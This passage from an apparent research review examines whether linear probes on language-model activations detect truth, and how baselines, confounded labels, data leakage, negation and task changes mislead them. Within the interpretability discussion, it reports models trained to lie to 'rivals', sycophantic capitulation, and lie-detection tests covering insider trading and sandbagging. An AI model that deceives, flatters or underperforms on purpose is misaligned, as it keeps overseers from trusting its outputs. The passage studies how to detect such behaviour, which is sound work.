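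The same probes flagged at most 43 percent of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar datasets, and sometimes almost none. Those datasets contain only harmful requests, so the figures depend entirely on the threshold. The probes may have ranked harmful requests above harmless ones better than the figures suggest.

Floors also depend on which simple inputs the researcher allows. In Garg's analysis of a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.74. It recovered 33 percent of the headroom above a floor based on the square's position and the move number. When the floor also included which player had placed a disc on each square, ignoring later flips, it rose to 0.80, above the probe's accuracy. For the language-model probes, nobody can compute the ceiling. Garg sets it to 1, which makes U too low, while a better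 wording decoder would raise the floor and lower U further. The normalised scores for those probes are therefore approximate, and a direct comparison with the floor is easier to trust.

### Training labels that fit two concepts

A truth probe can have an AUROC near 0 on a model that still represents the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the prompt states a secret bit and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell allies the bit and rivals the opposite. After training with rewards, Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which made it look as if the model had learned to hide the truth.

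With allies, the true bit and the answer required by the game are always the same, so the training labels cannot determine which of them the probe detects. With rivals they are always opposite, so a probe that scores 0.006 for the true bit necessarily scores 0.994 for the required answer. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, it scored 1.000 for the true bit on the same activations. That probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, so its score reflects joint training and does not measure transfer. It may also have been reading a copy of the bit retained from the prompt. Even so, its score rules out the explanation that the activations had lost the information.

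Jayabahu found a related problem in comparisons between conditions. Retraining the ally probe for each of 14 variants of Llama-3.1-8B's system prompt gave scores on rivals from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe trained once on a reference prompt and kept fixed scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same variants. On one variant, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both classified new ally conversations perfectly. The variation came mostly from changes in the probes, but someone who had only the retrained probes would have attributed it to the prompts.

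### False success in small samples

Studies of behaviour often have only a hundred or so examples, far fewer than the number of values in a single activation. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses 100 examples with 8,192 values per activation, and notes that a probe will fit such training data perfectly whether or not there is any real signal. A high score on the training examples is therefore almost no evidence of a real signal.

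Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, show how convincing a misleading transfer score can look. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then pushed back with replies such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the first answer was correct, the models switched to a wrong one 42 and 43 percent of the time, respectively. The researchers took the activation just before the second answer and looked for a direction that separates giving in from standing firm. To keep the question's topic out of the direction, they computed the difference in mean activation between the two outcomes within each question, then averaged over questions. They could do this because the same question could produce both outcomes under different kinds of pushback.

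In a pilot with 52 episodes from 13 questions, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 in Qwen on the training examples, meaning those used to derive it. When the researchers held out whole questions, the score dropped to 0.53. With 355 episodes, Qwen's score was 0.62 on the training examples and 0.58 on held-out questions. Llama's score was 0.71 on the training examples and 0.55 on held-out questions.

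To measure what the method scores by chance, they shuffled the labels within each question and reran the procedure 20 times. They set the threshold at the mean of the shuffled scores plus two standard deviations, which was 0.574 for Qwen and 0.581 for Llama. Llama's score of 0.548 is below its threshold, and Qwen's 0.582 is barely above. Qwen's score is also the best of 28 layers. The shuffled scores average 0.504, which suggests that they were not selected from the best layer in the same way. If so, Qwen's small excess over the threshold is even weaker evidence of transfer.

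Twenty shuffles are enough for a rough threshold but not for strong statistical evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which B is the number of shuffles and b is how many of them score at least as high as the real labels:

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

With 20 shuffles, p cannot be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048. Testing several layers or domains would require many more.

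A bug could also make a search fail, so Aamir and Bin Adil ran the same procedure on a positive control, a distinction they knew was present. They looked for a direction that separates prompts with pushback from prompts without it, and got a perfect score of 1.000 in both models. This shows that the procedure works, but not that it would find a subtle direction, because the control prompts differ in length and format and are very easy to separate. The shuffled scores are more informative about subtle directions, and the researchers estimate that a true AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 would have been well above the thresholds.

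Before the test, the researchers had also set a pass mark of at least 0.70 AUROC on held-out questions, which also had to be above the shuffle threshold. Both models failed, so the researchers did not run the ablation experiments they had planned for a direction that passed. The 0.70 cutoff is a judgment call, but setting it in advance kept them from deciding afterwards that 0.58 was good enough.

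Their null result covers only two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, one token position in the residual stream, and directions derived from 48 and 40 questions. Larger models may well have a usable direction, and other sycophancy studies have had more success with individual attention heads. Still, the result is a reason to doubt any direction supported only by a high score on a similarly small set of training examples.

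### Near-duplicates on both sides of the split

Aamir and Bin Adil held out whole questions because episodes about the same question share most of their text. If those episodes are split between the training and test sets, the probe can do well by recognising the question. This leakage can push a score in either direction.

In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes to detect when a passage contradicts what the model knows. The dataset contains two versions of each example, one with a contradiction and one without. When a random split separated the versions between the training and test sets, accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance, because the closest training example to each test example had the opposite label. Keeping both versions in the same set raised accuracy to 0.56. Someone who saw only the first score might have reported a reversed representation.

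More often, leakage inflates the score. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) probes for a quantity that changes slowly along a sequence, so a random split places test positions between very similar training positions. In one case, R² fell from 0.88 with a random split to 0.64 when the probe was trained on an early stretch and tested on the rest, and to 0.74 on new sequences. But the median over 240 combinations of model and process only fell from 0.986 to 0.970 and 0.976, respectively. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. Leakage is often harmless, but the only way to know is to run the stricter split. Separate training and test datasets can also leak, as the shared pairs in the city datasets show.

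### Random directions and random networks

Yen also tested whether the probe for contradictions transfers to a new task, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct split biographies into claims. Some biographies contained a deliberately altered year. The probe separated claims in which the model restored the true year from claims in which it copied the altered one, with an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer.

On the same 170 claims, 95 percent of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91. After a correction for testing 21 layers, only the probe at the last layer beat the random directions. That result also disappeared when Yen drew random directions that varied in the same way as the claims' activations. Probes trained on shuffled labels were a weaker test, since the real probe beat them at some layers where it did not beat random directions. Most of these results would have looked like successful transfer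 if they had been compared with a chance level of 0.5.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. It recommends comparing a trained network with copies whose weights are random. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on 100 randomised copies. A random network still passes on information about the words in its input, so this comparison is another way to measure a floor.

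These checks are easy to combine. *Represented but misread* (2026) probes a model for information about a text's authorship. It holds out whole groups of sources, shuffles labels within groups, and compares the probes with classifiers that use only character sequences, word sequences, surface statistics such as text length, or the model's input vectors before any processing.

### Control tasks and conditional probing

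An earlier worry was that the probe itself might learn the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label words by part of speech. They built a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, which a probe can only learn by memorising words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe got 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its nearly identical accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about the activations.

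*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the language model had random weights, so it depends on how easily the activations reveal which word is present as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the control task.

Selectivity does not detect confounds, which is the more serious limitation for transfer. A probe that responds to formality instead of honesty can still have high selectivity, because it can do well on its real task and badly on random labels. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, which overstates what selectivity shows.

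Conditional probing deals more directly with what the input gives away. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline B and another on the baseline together with the activation h:

gain = score(B, h) − score(B)

Subtracting the baseline's score from the score of a probe on the activation alone can give the wrong answer. Suppose a word's identity determines its part of speech 90 percent of the time, and the activation carries information only about the exceptions. A probe on the activation alone would do worse than the baseline, which uses only the word's identity, but a probe on both could be almost perfect, a gain of nearly 10 points over the baseline. In the language model RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already present in the input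 vectors fades.

The gain, however, has no ceiling to compare it with. In Garg's meta-analysis experiment, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the data changed, but the headroom, estimated with the same kind of linear decoder, also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The share of the headroom that the activations and baseline together recovered stayed at 0.95, although the gain alone would suggest that the model's representation had become half as informative.

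## Does a truth direction found on one task work on others?

The first studies of truth probes found that they transferred, at least between topics. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained a small neural network on the activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 83 percent for LLaMA-2-7B and 71 percent for the older OPT-6.7B. The same kind of network got only 54 percent when trained on vectors from BERT, so the wording of the sentences probably explains little of the transfer. For LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy ranged from 92 percent on cities to 69 percent on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models had read less about the elements, in which case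 part of the gap comes from missing knowledge rather than a different direction.

A few months earlier, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had made a broader claim with a method that needs no labels. Contrast-consistent search takes each yes-or-no question twice, once with "Yes" attached as the answer and once with "No". It then looks for a direction that assigns the two versions probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, that make logical sense together. Training minimises the average of

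(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues also subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the "No" versions, so that the probe cannot just detect which word is present.

They tested the method on ten datasets, from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. Its accuracy averaged 71.2 percent, against 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for logistic regression trained with labels. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent in transfer tests, and they concluded that models may have a "task-agnostic" representation of truth. However, the method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so they scored each test set under whichever labelling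 gave the higher accuracy, and a direction that reversed between two tasks would have counted as a success.

Marks and Tegmark used simpler material, plain statements whose truth the models very likely knew. Directions found on number comparisons transferred almost perfectly to Spanish translations with all three training methods they tried, and transfer generally improved with model size. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while in LLaMA-2-70B the two kinds of statement shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract concepts, although a rule about wording could also have produced the opposite directions in the 13B model.

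### Why negation reverses a probe

Negation was the first serious problem. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA-30B and got 69 to 88 percent accuracy when holding out each of the original six topics in turn. They then negated some statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37 to 41 percent on negated scientific facts and 43 to 56 percent on negated statements about companies.

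Adding the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on negated facts to only between 53 and 60 percent.

Contrast-consistent search did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on statements paired with their negations, and its accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent, where 50 is the lowest possible score. At two of the three layers tested, the probe had learned to detect negation. It gave affirmative sentences an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated ones an average of at most 0.04, regardless of truth. These outputs satisfy the formula above almost perfectly, since the two probabilities add up to about 1 and one of them is close to 0. Logical consistency alone can't identify truth, because many other properties are just as consistent.

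Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that the labelled probes might have learned instead of truth, such as "true and contains no negation". A probe for that property would classify every negated statement as false and be right about half the time. The scores near 37 percent suggest something closer to what Marks and Tegmark call "close association", meaning that the subject and the rest of the statement belong together. Such a probe would classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true because the earth is associated with orbiting the sun.

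Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024), where they found that truth varies along two directions in activation space. The general direction, t_G, separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The polarity-dependent direction, t_P, also separates them, but with the sign reversed for negated statements. Their classifier, which accounts for both directions, distinguished simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy.

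We can illustrate the reversal with two sentences, assuming that t_G and t_P are perpendicular, that truth moves an activation by a along t_G and by b along t_P, and that nothing else varies.

- "The city of Paris is in France" is true and affirmative, so its coordinates are (a, b).
- "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is also true, but it is negated, so its coordinates are (a, −b).

The second coordinate amounts to whether the city is in the country the sentence names. Paris is in France and not in Australia, so the two sentences get opposite values even though both are true.

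Suppose a probe is trained only on affirmative statements. True ones sit at (a, b) and false ones at (−a, −b), so the difference in means points along (a, b). A true negated statement then scores a² − b², and a false one scores the opposite. The probe therefore works on negated statements only if a² is larger than b².

| a | b | Score of "Paris is in France" | Score of "Paris is not in Australia" | AUROC on negated statements |
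|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0 |

In all three rows the probe is perfect on affirmative statements, so its score there gives no warning.

If the training set contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the second coordinate averages out and only t_G remains. This would explain why Marks and Tegmark got better transfer after adding negated cities to the training data. It may also explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's additions helped so little. They added 550 negated statements to more than 16,000 affirmative ones, and in the toy model such a mixture shrinks the second coordinate by only about 7 percent. This estimate is rough because their probe was a nonlinear network.

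### How the balance shifts between layers

*Truth is Universal* analyses a single layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on nine tasks of increasing difficulty.

| Task | What has to be checked | Example (some shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
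| F2 | Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 in Greece. |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
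| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

A probe trained on F0 is almost perfect on new F0 statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements (F1), it ranks false statements above true ones until layer 10, but ranks them correctly by the middle layers. All of these layers would look equally good if the probe were tested only on F0.

Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lies along each of the two directions. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of it and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was shrinking.

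In the toy model, the cosine similarity between the direction for affirmative statements and the direction for negated ones is

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

Using the measured shares as a² and b² gives about −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12, and positive values after that. Marks and Tegmark had already seen this progression in plots of LLaMA-2-13B, where plain and negated city statements separated along opposite directions in early layers, then along perpendicular ones, and finally along the same one. They interpret this to mean that the model first computes something like close association and only later a more abstract feature that takes the "not" into account.

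*Truth is Universal* analyses layer 12, where its two directions are equally important, apparently because t_P is fading there while t_G is growing stronger. The same analysis would have found mostly t_P at layer 7 and mostly t_G after layer 12. This weakens the claim that models represent truth in a two-dimensional subspace, but not the claim that a general direction exists, since t_G becomes more prominent with depth.

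Depth can't fully explain the failures on negation, however. Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, well past the point where the changeover should have finished, and their probes still failed. They also used an older model and more varied statements, and took the activation just before the full stop instead of at it, any of which could have contributed to the failure.

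### Counting and arithmetic

Truth becomes readable at different depths for different tasks. Probes for F0 to F3 were nearly perfect in early to middle layers, while probes for F4, F5 and arithmetic reached their best scores in much later layers. F3 looks like a counting task, but a model can solve it without counting by checking whether both cities are in the country. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list from two cities to three, the AUROC of a probe trained on the task itself fell from about 1.0 to about 0.8, and lengthening it to five made little further difference. The need to count seems to matter more than the length of the list.

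Testing only one layer can therefore make truth look more or less general than it is. At an early layer, a researcher would find a truth direction for cities and none for arithmetic. At layer 25, however, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic has an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0 to F2. A direction that separates "37 + 15 = 52" from a wrong sum also separates true from false statements about cities, which is perhaps the paper's best evidence that recall and calculation share something.

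Probes transferred much less well to harder tasks. Those trained on F0 did well on F1, F2 and F3 but poorly on F4 and F5. Probes trained on A1 lost accuracy on A2 and more on A3. Training on A2 instead didn't help much, since those probes stayed below 0.65 on A3. Poulis and colleagues found this pattern in all four models they tested, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters.

These failures have at least two causes. On F4, a probe trained on the task itself clearly beats one transferred from F3, so the activations contain information that the transferred probe misses. On A3, the information may be weak or hard to read with a linear probe. With one of the prompts, even A3's own probe reached only 0.59, and a transferred probe could hardly have done better. The model may often fail to distinguish the correct value of (37 + 15)/(12 − 8), which is 13, from a wrong one, particularly as the wrong results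 in these datasets are off by at most 10. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers, so they can't tell whether a model fails to work out the result or works it out and represents its correctness in some other way.

### Asking the model to judge

Most of this work presents bare statements, without prompting the model to evaluate them. Poulis and colleagues used a prompt that asks "Is the following correct?" before the statement and ends with "Answer:". With this prompt, the truth directions for F0 to F2 were nearly perpendicular to those for bare statements. But directions from differently worded instructions to judge truth were close to one another.

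The question alone does not cause this shift. When they kept the question but removed "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference, so the punctuation doesn't explain it either. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with a nonsense sentence, "Green table running bright", the directions still shifted, though less than with a real question.

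Probes sometimes transferred even though the directions were nearly perpendicular. When Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained on bare F0 and F1 statements to the prompts with a question, performance dropped sharply only at certain layers. For F3 to F5, performance dropped consistently. Arithmetic probes lost only some of their accuracy.

When prompts asked for a judgement, transfer between tasks was often better than for bare statements. At layer 25, the average AUROC on F0 to F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.00 for probes trained on A1. Probes trained on A2, which had transferred weakly with bare statements, reached 0.96. The nonsense sentence did not produce this improvement, so the request to judge seems to matter. In the two Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly for probes trained on the counting tasks. Transfer to the harder tasks remained poor with every prompt.

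One possible explanation is that a model asked for a verdict converts very different problems into the same kind of "yes" or "no". When the prompt ends with "Answer:", the last activation is also used to predict the next word. A probe trained there may therefore partly detect the reply the model is about to give rather than the truth of the statement.

### Statements the model reads and answers it writes

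The label in a truth dataset can refer to input truth, which is whether a statement given to the model is true, or output correctness, which is whether an answer the model wrote is right. Papers on both use phrases such as "geometry of truth", and part of their disagreement comes from comparing results on one with results on the other.

Marks and Tegmark study only input truth, the truth of statements the model reads, and they explicitly exclude question answering. By their definition, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. Poulis and colleagues also study only input truth. The work of Burns and colleagues falls between reading statements and answering questions, because their models read a question with a candidate answer that the researchers attached.

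Predicting the two labels can require quite different information. Any recent model can recognise that a statement such as "The city of Paris is in Australia" is false. But when a model writes a wrong answer itself, this is often because it has not learned the right one. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a model placing Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco, in Niger. If the model has never learned where Tiztoutine is, its activations may contain no sign that "Niger" is false, although they may well show that the answer was a guess. A probe for output correctness could then do well by detecting uncertainty or the difficulty of the question.

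Models sometimes write sentences that they could correctly classify as false if given them as input. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a model generates one word at a time, so it can start a sentence that is hard to finish both naturally and correctly, such as "Pluto is the smallest". In such cases, a direction that tracks whether input statements are true could also detect errors in the output.

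Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on all six topics and applied it to 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written. The best AUROC was 0.76, clearly better than chance, but accuracy was at most 64 percent because the probe classified too many sentences as true. Setting the threshold on some of the new sentences raised accuracy to 71 percent. The best layer also changed, from 20 for sentences given to the model to 28 for sentences it wrote. Some of the errors may come from incorrect labels. For instance, the human judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter.

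In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) revisited the problem using more plausible false statements and datasets built from models' own answers to questions. They partly confirmed the earlier findings but found that generalization to text written by the models remained difficult.

A model may have more than one internal signal for whether its output is correct. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes one signal that depends on information flowing from the question to the answer and another that comes from the answer alone. A probe trained on bare statements has little opportunity to learn the first signal, because those statements have no question attached.

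### Seven question-answering datasets

The strongest negative result is about whether a model's own answers are correct. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions from seven datasets and used another language model to mark each answer against the reference. Natural Questions and SimpleQA contain general factual questions. TriviaQA and SQuAD also cover general topics but supply a passage to read. BioASQ is about biology, SVAMP contains simple arithmetic problems, and GSM8K harder mathematical word problems. The main experiments use activations from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at the token that ends the answer. An earlier layer, a different token and two other models gave similar results.

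Azizian and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others. For most pairs, the probe performed substantially worse than one trained on the test dataset itself. The exceptions were TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all mainly require recalling facts. Probes trained on any one of these worked on the other two, but this transfer did not extend to biology and mathematics.

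They offer three pieces of geometric evidence for why transfer fails. The first is that most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which they describe as near-orthogonal, while the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a similarity above 0.7. "Near-orthogonal" is a loose description, because a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Probes with a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 may therefore have a good deal in common.

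The correlation between cosine and transfer is 0.59 (R² = 0.35), so cosine accounts for about a third of the variation in how well probes transfer. A correlation of this size can't establish Azizian and colleagues' claim that the geometry causes the drops.

They also trained sparse probes, which use as few of the 3,584 coordinates as possible. A penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, λ Σ|θᵢ|, drives most weights to exactly zero. The sparse probes were as accurate as the ordinary ones. For most pairs of datasets, the coordinates used by the two probes overlapped by less than 15 percent, but the overlap was more than 30 percent for pairs where the probes transferred well.

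An overlap of 15 percent is hard to interpret as evidence of separate representations without a baseline. A sparsity penalty tends to keep one of several coordinates that carry similar information and discard the rest, and small differences in the data can change which one it keeps. Two sparse probes trained on different halves of the same dataset might therefore also share few coordinates, and their overlap would be the natural baseline.

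Finally, a two-dimensional plot of the activations showed separate clusters for most tasks, while the difference between right and wrong answers was much less visible. This result also has more than one possible explanation, because two clusters can lie far apart and still divide into right and wrong answers along parallel directions. A probe trained on one cluster would then rank the examples in the other well. The drop in AUROC is better evidence of a difference between tasks than the clusters are.

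Hadas Orgad and colleagues had reported similar failures in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), where they also trained probes for output correctness on one dataset and tested them on another. They compared each transferred probe with a baseline that uses only the model's output probabilities. The patterns of transfer differed between models, which they took as a sign that models may encode truthfulness through different mechanisms.

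Azizian and colleagues' result therefore doesn't contradict Marks and Tegmark's as directly as the two titles suggest. A model could have one direction for the truth of simple statements and still make mistakes in biology and in arithmetic for reasons that appear differently in its activations. But the distinction between input and output explains only part of the disagreement, because Poulis and colleagues found limits on transfer among statements the model only reads. In both kinds of study, probes transfer best between tasks that require recalling a fact and worse when the new task requires several steps of reasoning.

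All of these pairwise failures come from probes trained on narrow datasets. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, got better transfer by training on more than 40 datasets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that general and task-specific truth directions coexist.

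## Is there a general truth direction even where transfer fails?

Two domains may share a truth direction even when a probe trained on one fails on the other. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* explains how this could happen. A probe trained on one domain usually combines a general signal with signals specific to that domain. On a new domain, the specific signals only add noise, which can obscure the general one.

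An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that in every domain, true and false statements average 1 and −1 along a shared general axis, and 3 and −3 along an axis specific to that domain. All axes have random variation with a standard deviation of 1. A difference-in-means probe trained on domain A then weights A's own axis three times as heavily as the general one. This probe is almost perfect on A, but its AUROC on domain B is 0.67, although a probe along the general axis alone would score 0.92 on both.

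Training on more domains helps because it reinforces the general parts and averages out the domain-specific ones. The table shows the scores of a difference-in-means probe trained on equal shares of several such domains. For comparison, it includes a case with no general axis, where each domain has only its own axis.

| Training domains | General axis: score on training domains | General axis: score on a new domain | No general axis: score on training domains | No general axis: score on a new domain |
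|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With ten domains or fewer, the score on the training domains is high whether or not a general axis exists, so only the score on a new domain clearly separates the two cases.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues built datasets for five kinds of truth:

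- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical ("I told the jury the correct information")

The first four datasets contain about 1,200 claims each, half of them false. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote the claims and then falsified them, for example by changing a number ("Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes") or a name ("Captain America's real name is Tony Stark"). Each claim appears as the model's reply to "Please tell me a fact." The ethical dataset has 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing collection, each with a verdict on whether the action is wrong.

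To collect sycophantic lies, they asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert who prefers a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model switches from its earlier answer to the expert's, which happened in 8.5 percent of cases. The matching honest reply has the same question and biography, except that the expert prefers the model's earlier answer. The model agrees with the expert in both replies, so a probe can't separate the two by detecting agreement.

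In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie. The researchers also used three existing tests in which the model has a reason to deceive: insider trading, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and role play.

Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four and on some of the three existing tests, but scored about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. The score on the expectation-inverted data fits neither a probe that tracks only factual truth, which should give a reversed score, nor one that tracks whether the reply is what the user asked for, which should score near 1.

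The joint probe did about as well on each of the ten datasets as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that the single-dataset probes had failed to find it.

However, all ten test domains were also training domains, and the ten-domain row of the table suggests that a sum of unrelated directions could have done as well. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026), a study of vision-language models, acknowledges the same problem with its own subspace, whose high accuracy on ten image datasets could simply come from training on those ten. The study therefore also trained separate subspaces on only texture images and only aircraft images. In the middle layers, these became more aligned with the ten-dataset subspace, but each still worked best on its own type of image. The paper concludes that training had combined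 shared features with dataset-specific ones.

The expectation-inverted data make the joint probe harder to interpret. "Paris is the capital of France" is honest in the empirical dataset, but an equally true statement is a lie in the inverted one. A probe that reads only factual truth can't get both right. Adding a term for which instruction the prompt contains doesn't help, because that term shifts true and false statements equally. Jayabahu makes the same point about the game with allies and rivals. The joint probe must therefore use something more. It may have found a feature for honesty relative to what the user asked, which would be an interesting discovery, or it may have added a direction that works only for the inverted dataset. Its score would look the same in either case.

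### Removing directions to see what remains

Ying and colleagues also tried to isolate general and specific directions by erasing information from the activations. Their first method, Stratified INLP, builds on iterative nullspace projection. It trains a probe on all domains together, scales its direction w to length 1, and removes the part of every activation that lies along it:

h → h − (h · w)w

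It then trains a new probe on what remains and repeats. Each round gives a direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. The second stage starts from activations with these general directions removed and repeats the process separately for each domain. In the full version, intermediate rounds also remove directions shared by some groups of domains.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next four also worked across the domains. Each second-stage direction worked well in its own domain but was close to chance elsewhere. This is good evidence that the activations contain signals specific to each dataset, but those signals may not be about truth. For example, Gemini may have left different traces when falsifying fictional and logical claims, and the paper acknowledges that model-written data can contain such cues.

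Finding five general directions in succession does not show that truth has five general representations. A probe's direction rarely matches the difference between the class averages, so removing it leaves part of that difference for the next probe. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared iterative projection with a method that searches for the most damaging direction to remove. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, removing one direction chosen by the search lowered the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.505, while 32 rounds of iterative projection left it at about 0.75.

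The other erasure method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), changes activations as little as possible while making a label unreadable to any linear probe. For a true-or-false label, the edit is

h → h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference in means, μ the average activation and Σ the covariance. After the edit, true and false examples have the same average.

Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth at a time and retrained all the probes. Performance on the erased kind fell to chance. Probes for the other kinds remained perfect on their own data, but now transferred well to some kinds and failed completely on others. The researchers infer that some directions are shared by several kinds of truth but not by all. If all kinds had relied on a single direction, erasing it should have made every kind unreadable, and if each had relied only on its own, erasing one should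 not have affected transfer among the others.

They then estimated how widely the directions are shared. They modeled a probe's score on another domain as a sum of contributions from the subspaces that the two domains share, and looked for the smallest total capacity that reproduces the scores before and after erasure. In this estimate, most of the capacity is in subspaces shared by three to six domains, and much less is in a single subspace shared by all.

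This estimate assumes that erasing one domain removes every subspace it shares with others. That assumption is false in the invented example, where domain A's difference in means lies mostly along its own axis. Erasing that difference makes truth unreadable in A but leaves domain B with nine tenths of its shift along the general axis. The calculation could therefore underestimate a fully general direction. The loss of transfer between particular domains is better evidence of partial sharing because it doesn't depend on the capacity model.

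### Steering with general and specific directions

To find out whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues steered a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 1,024 factual questions with verified answers. They paired each correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(a⁺ | question) − log P(a⁻ | question)

before and after adding a direction at layer 15. An increase means that the model favours the correct answer more strongly.

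The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The odds of the correct answer over the wrong one rose by about 5 percent in the first case and fell by about 7 percent in the second. The paper describes these small changes as changes in confidence that do not reliably flip answers.

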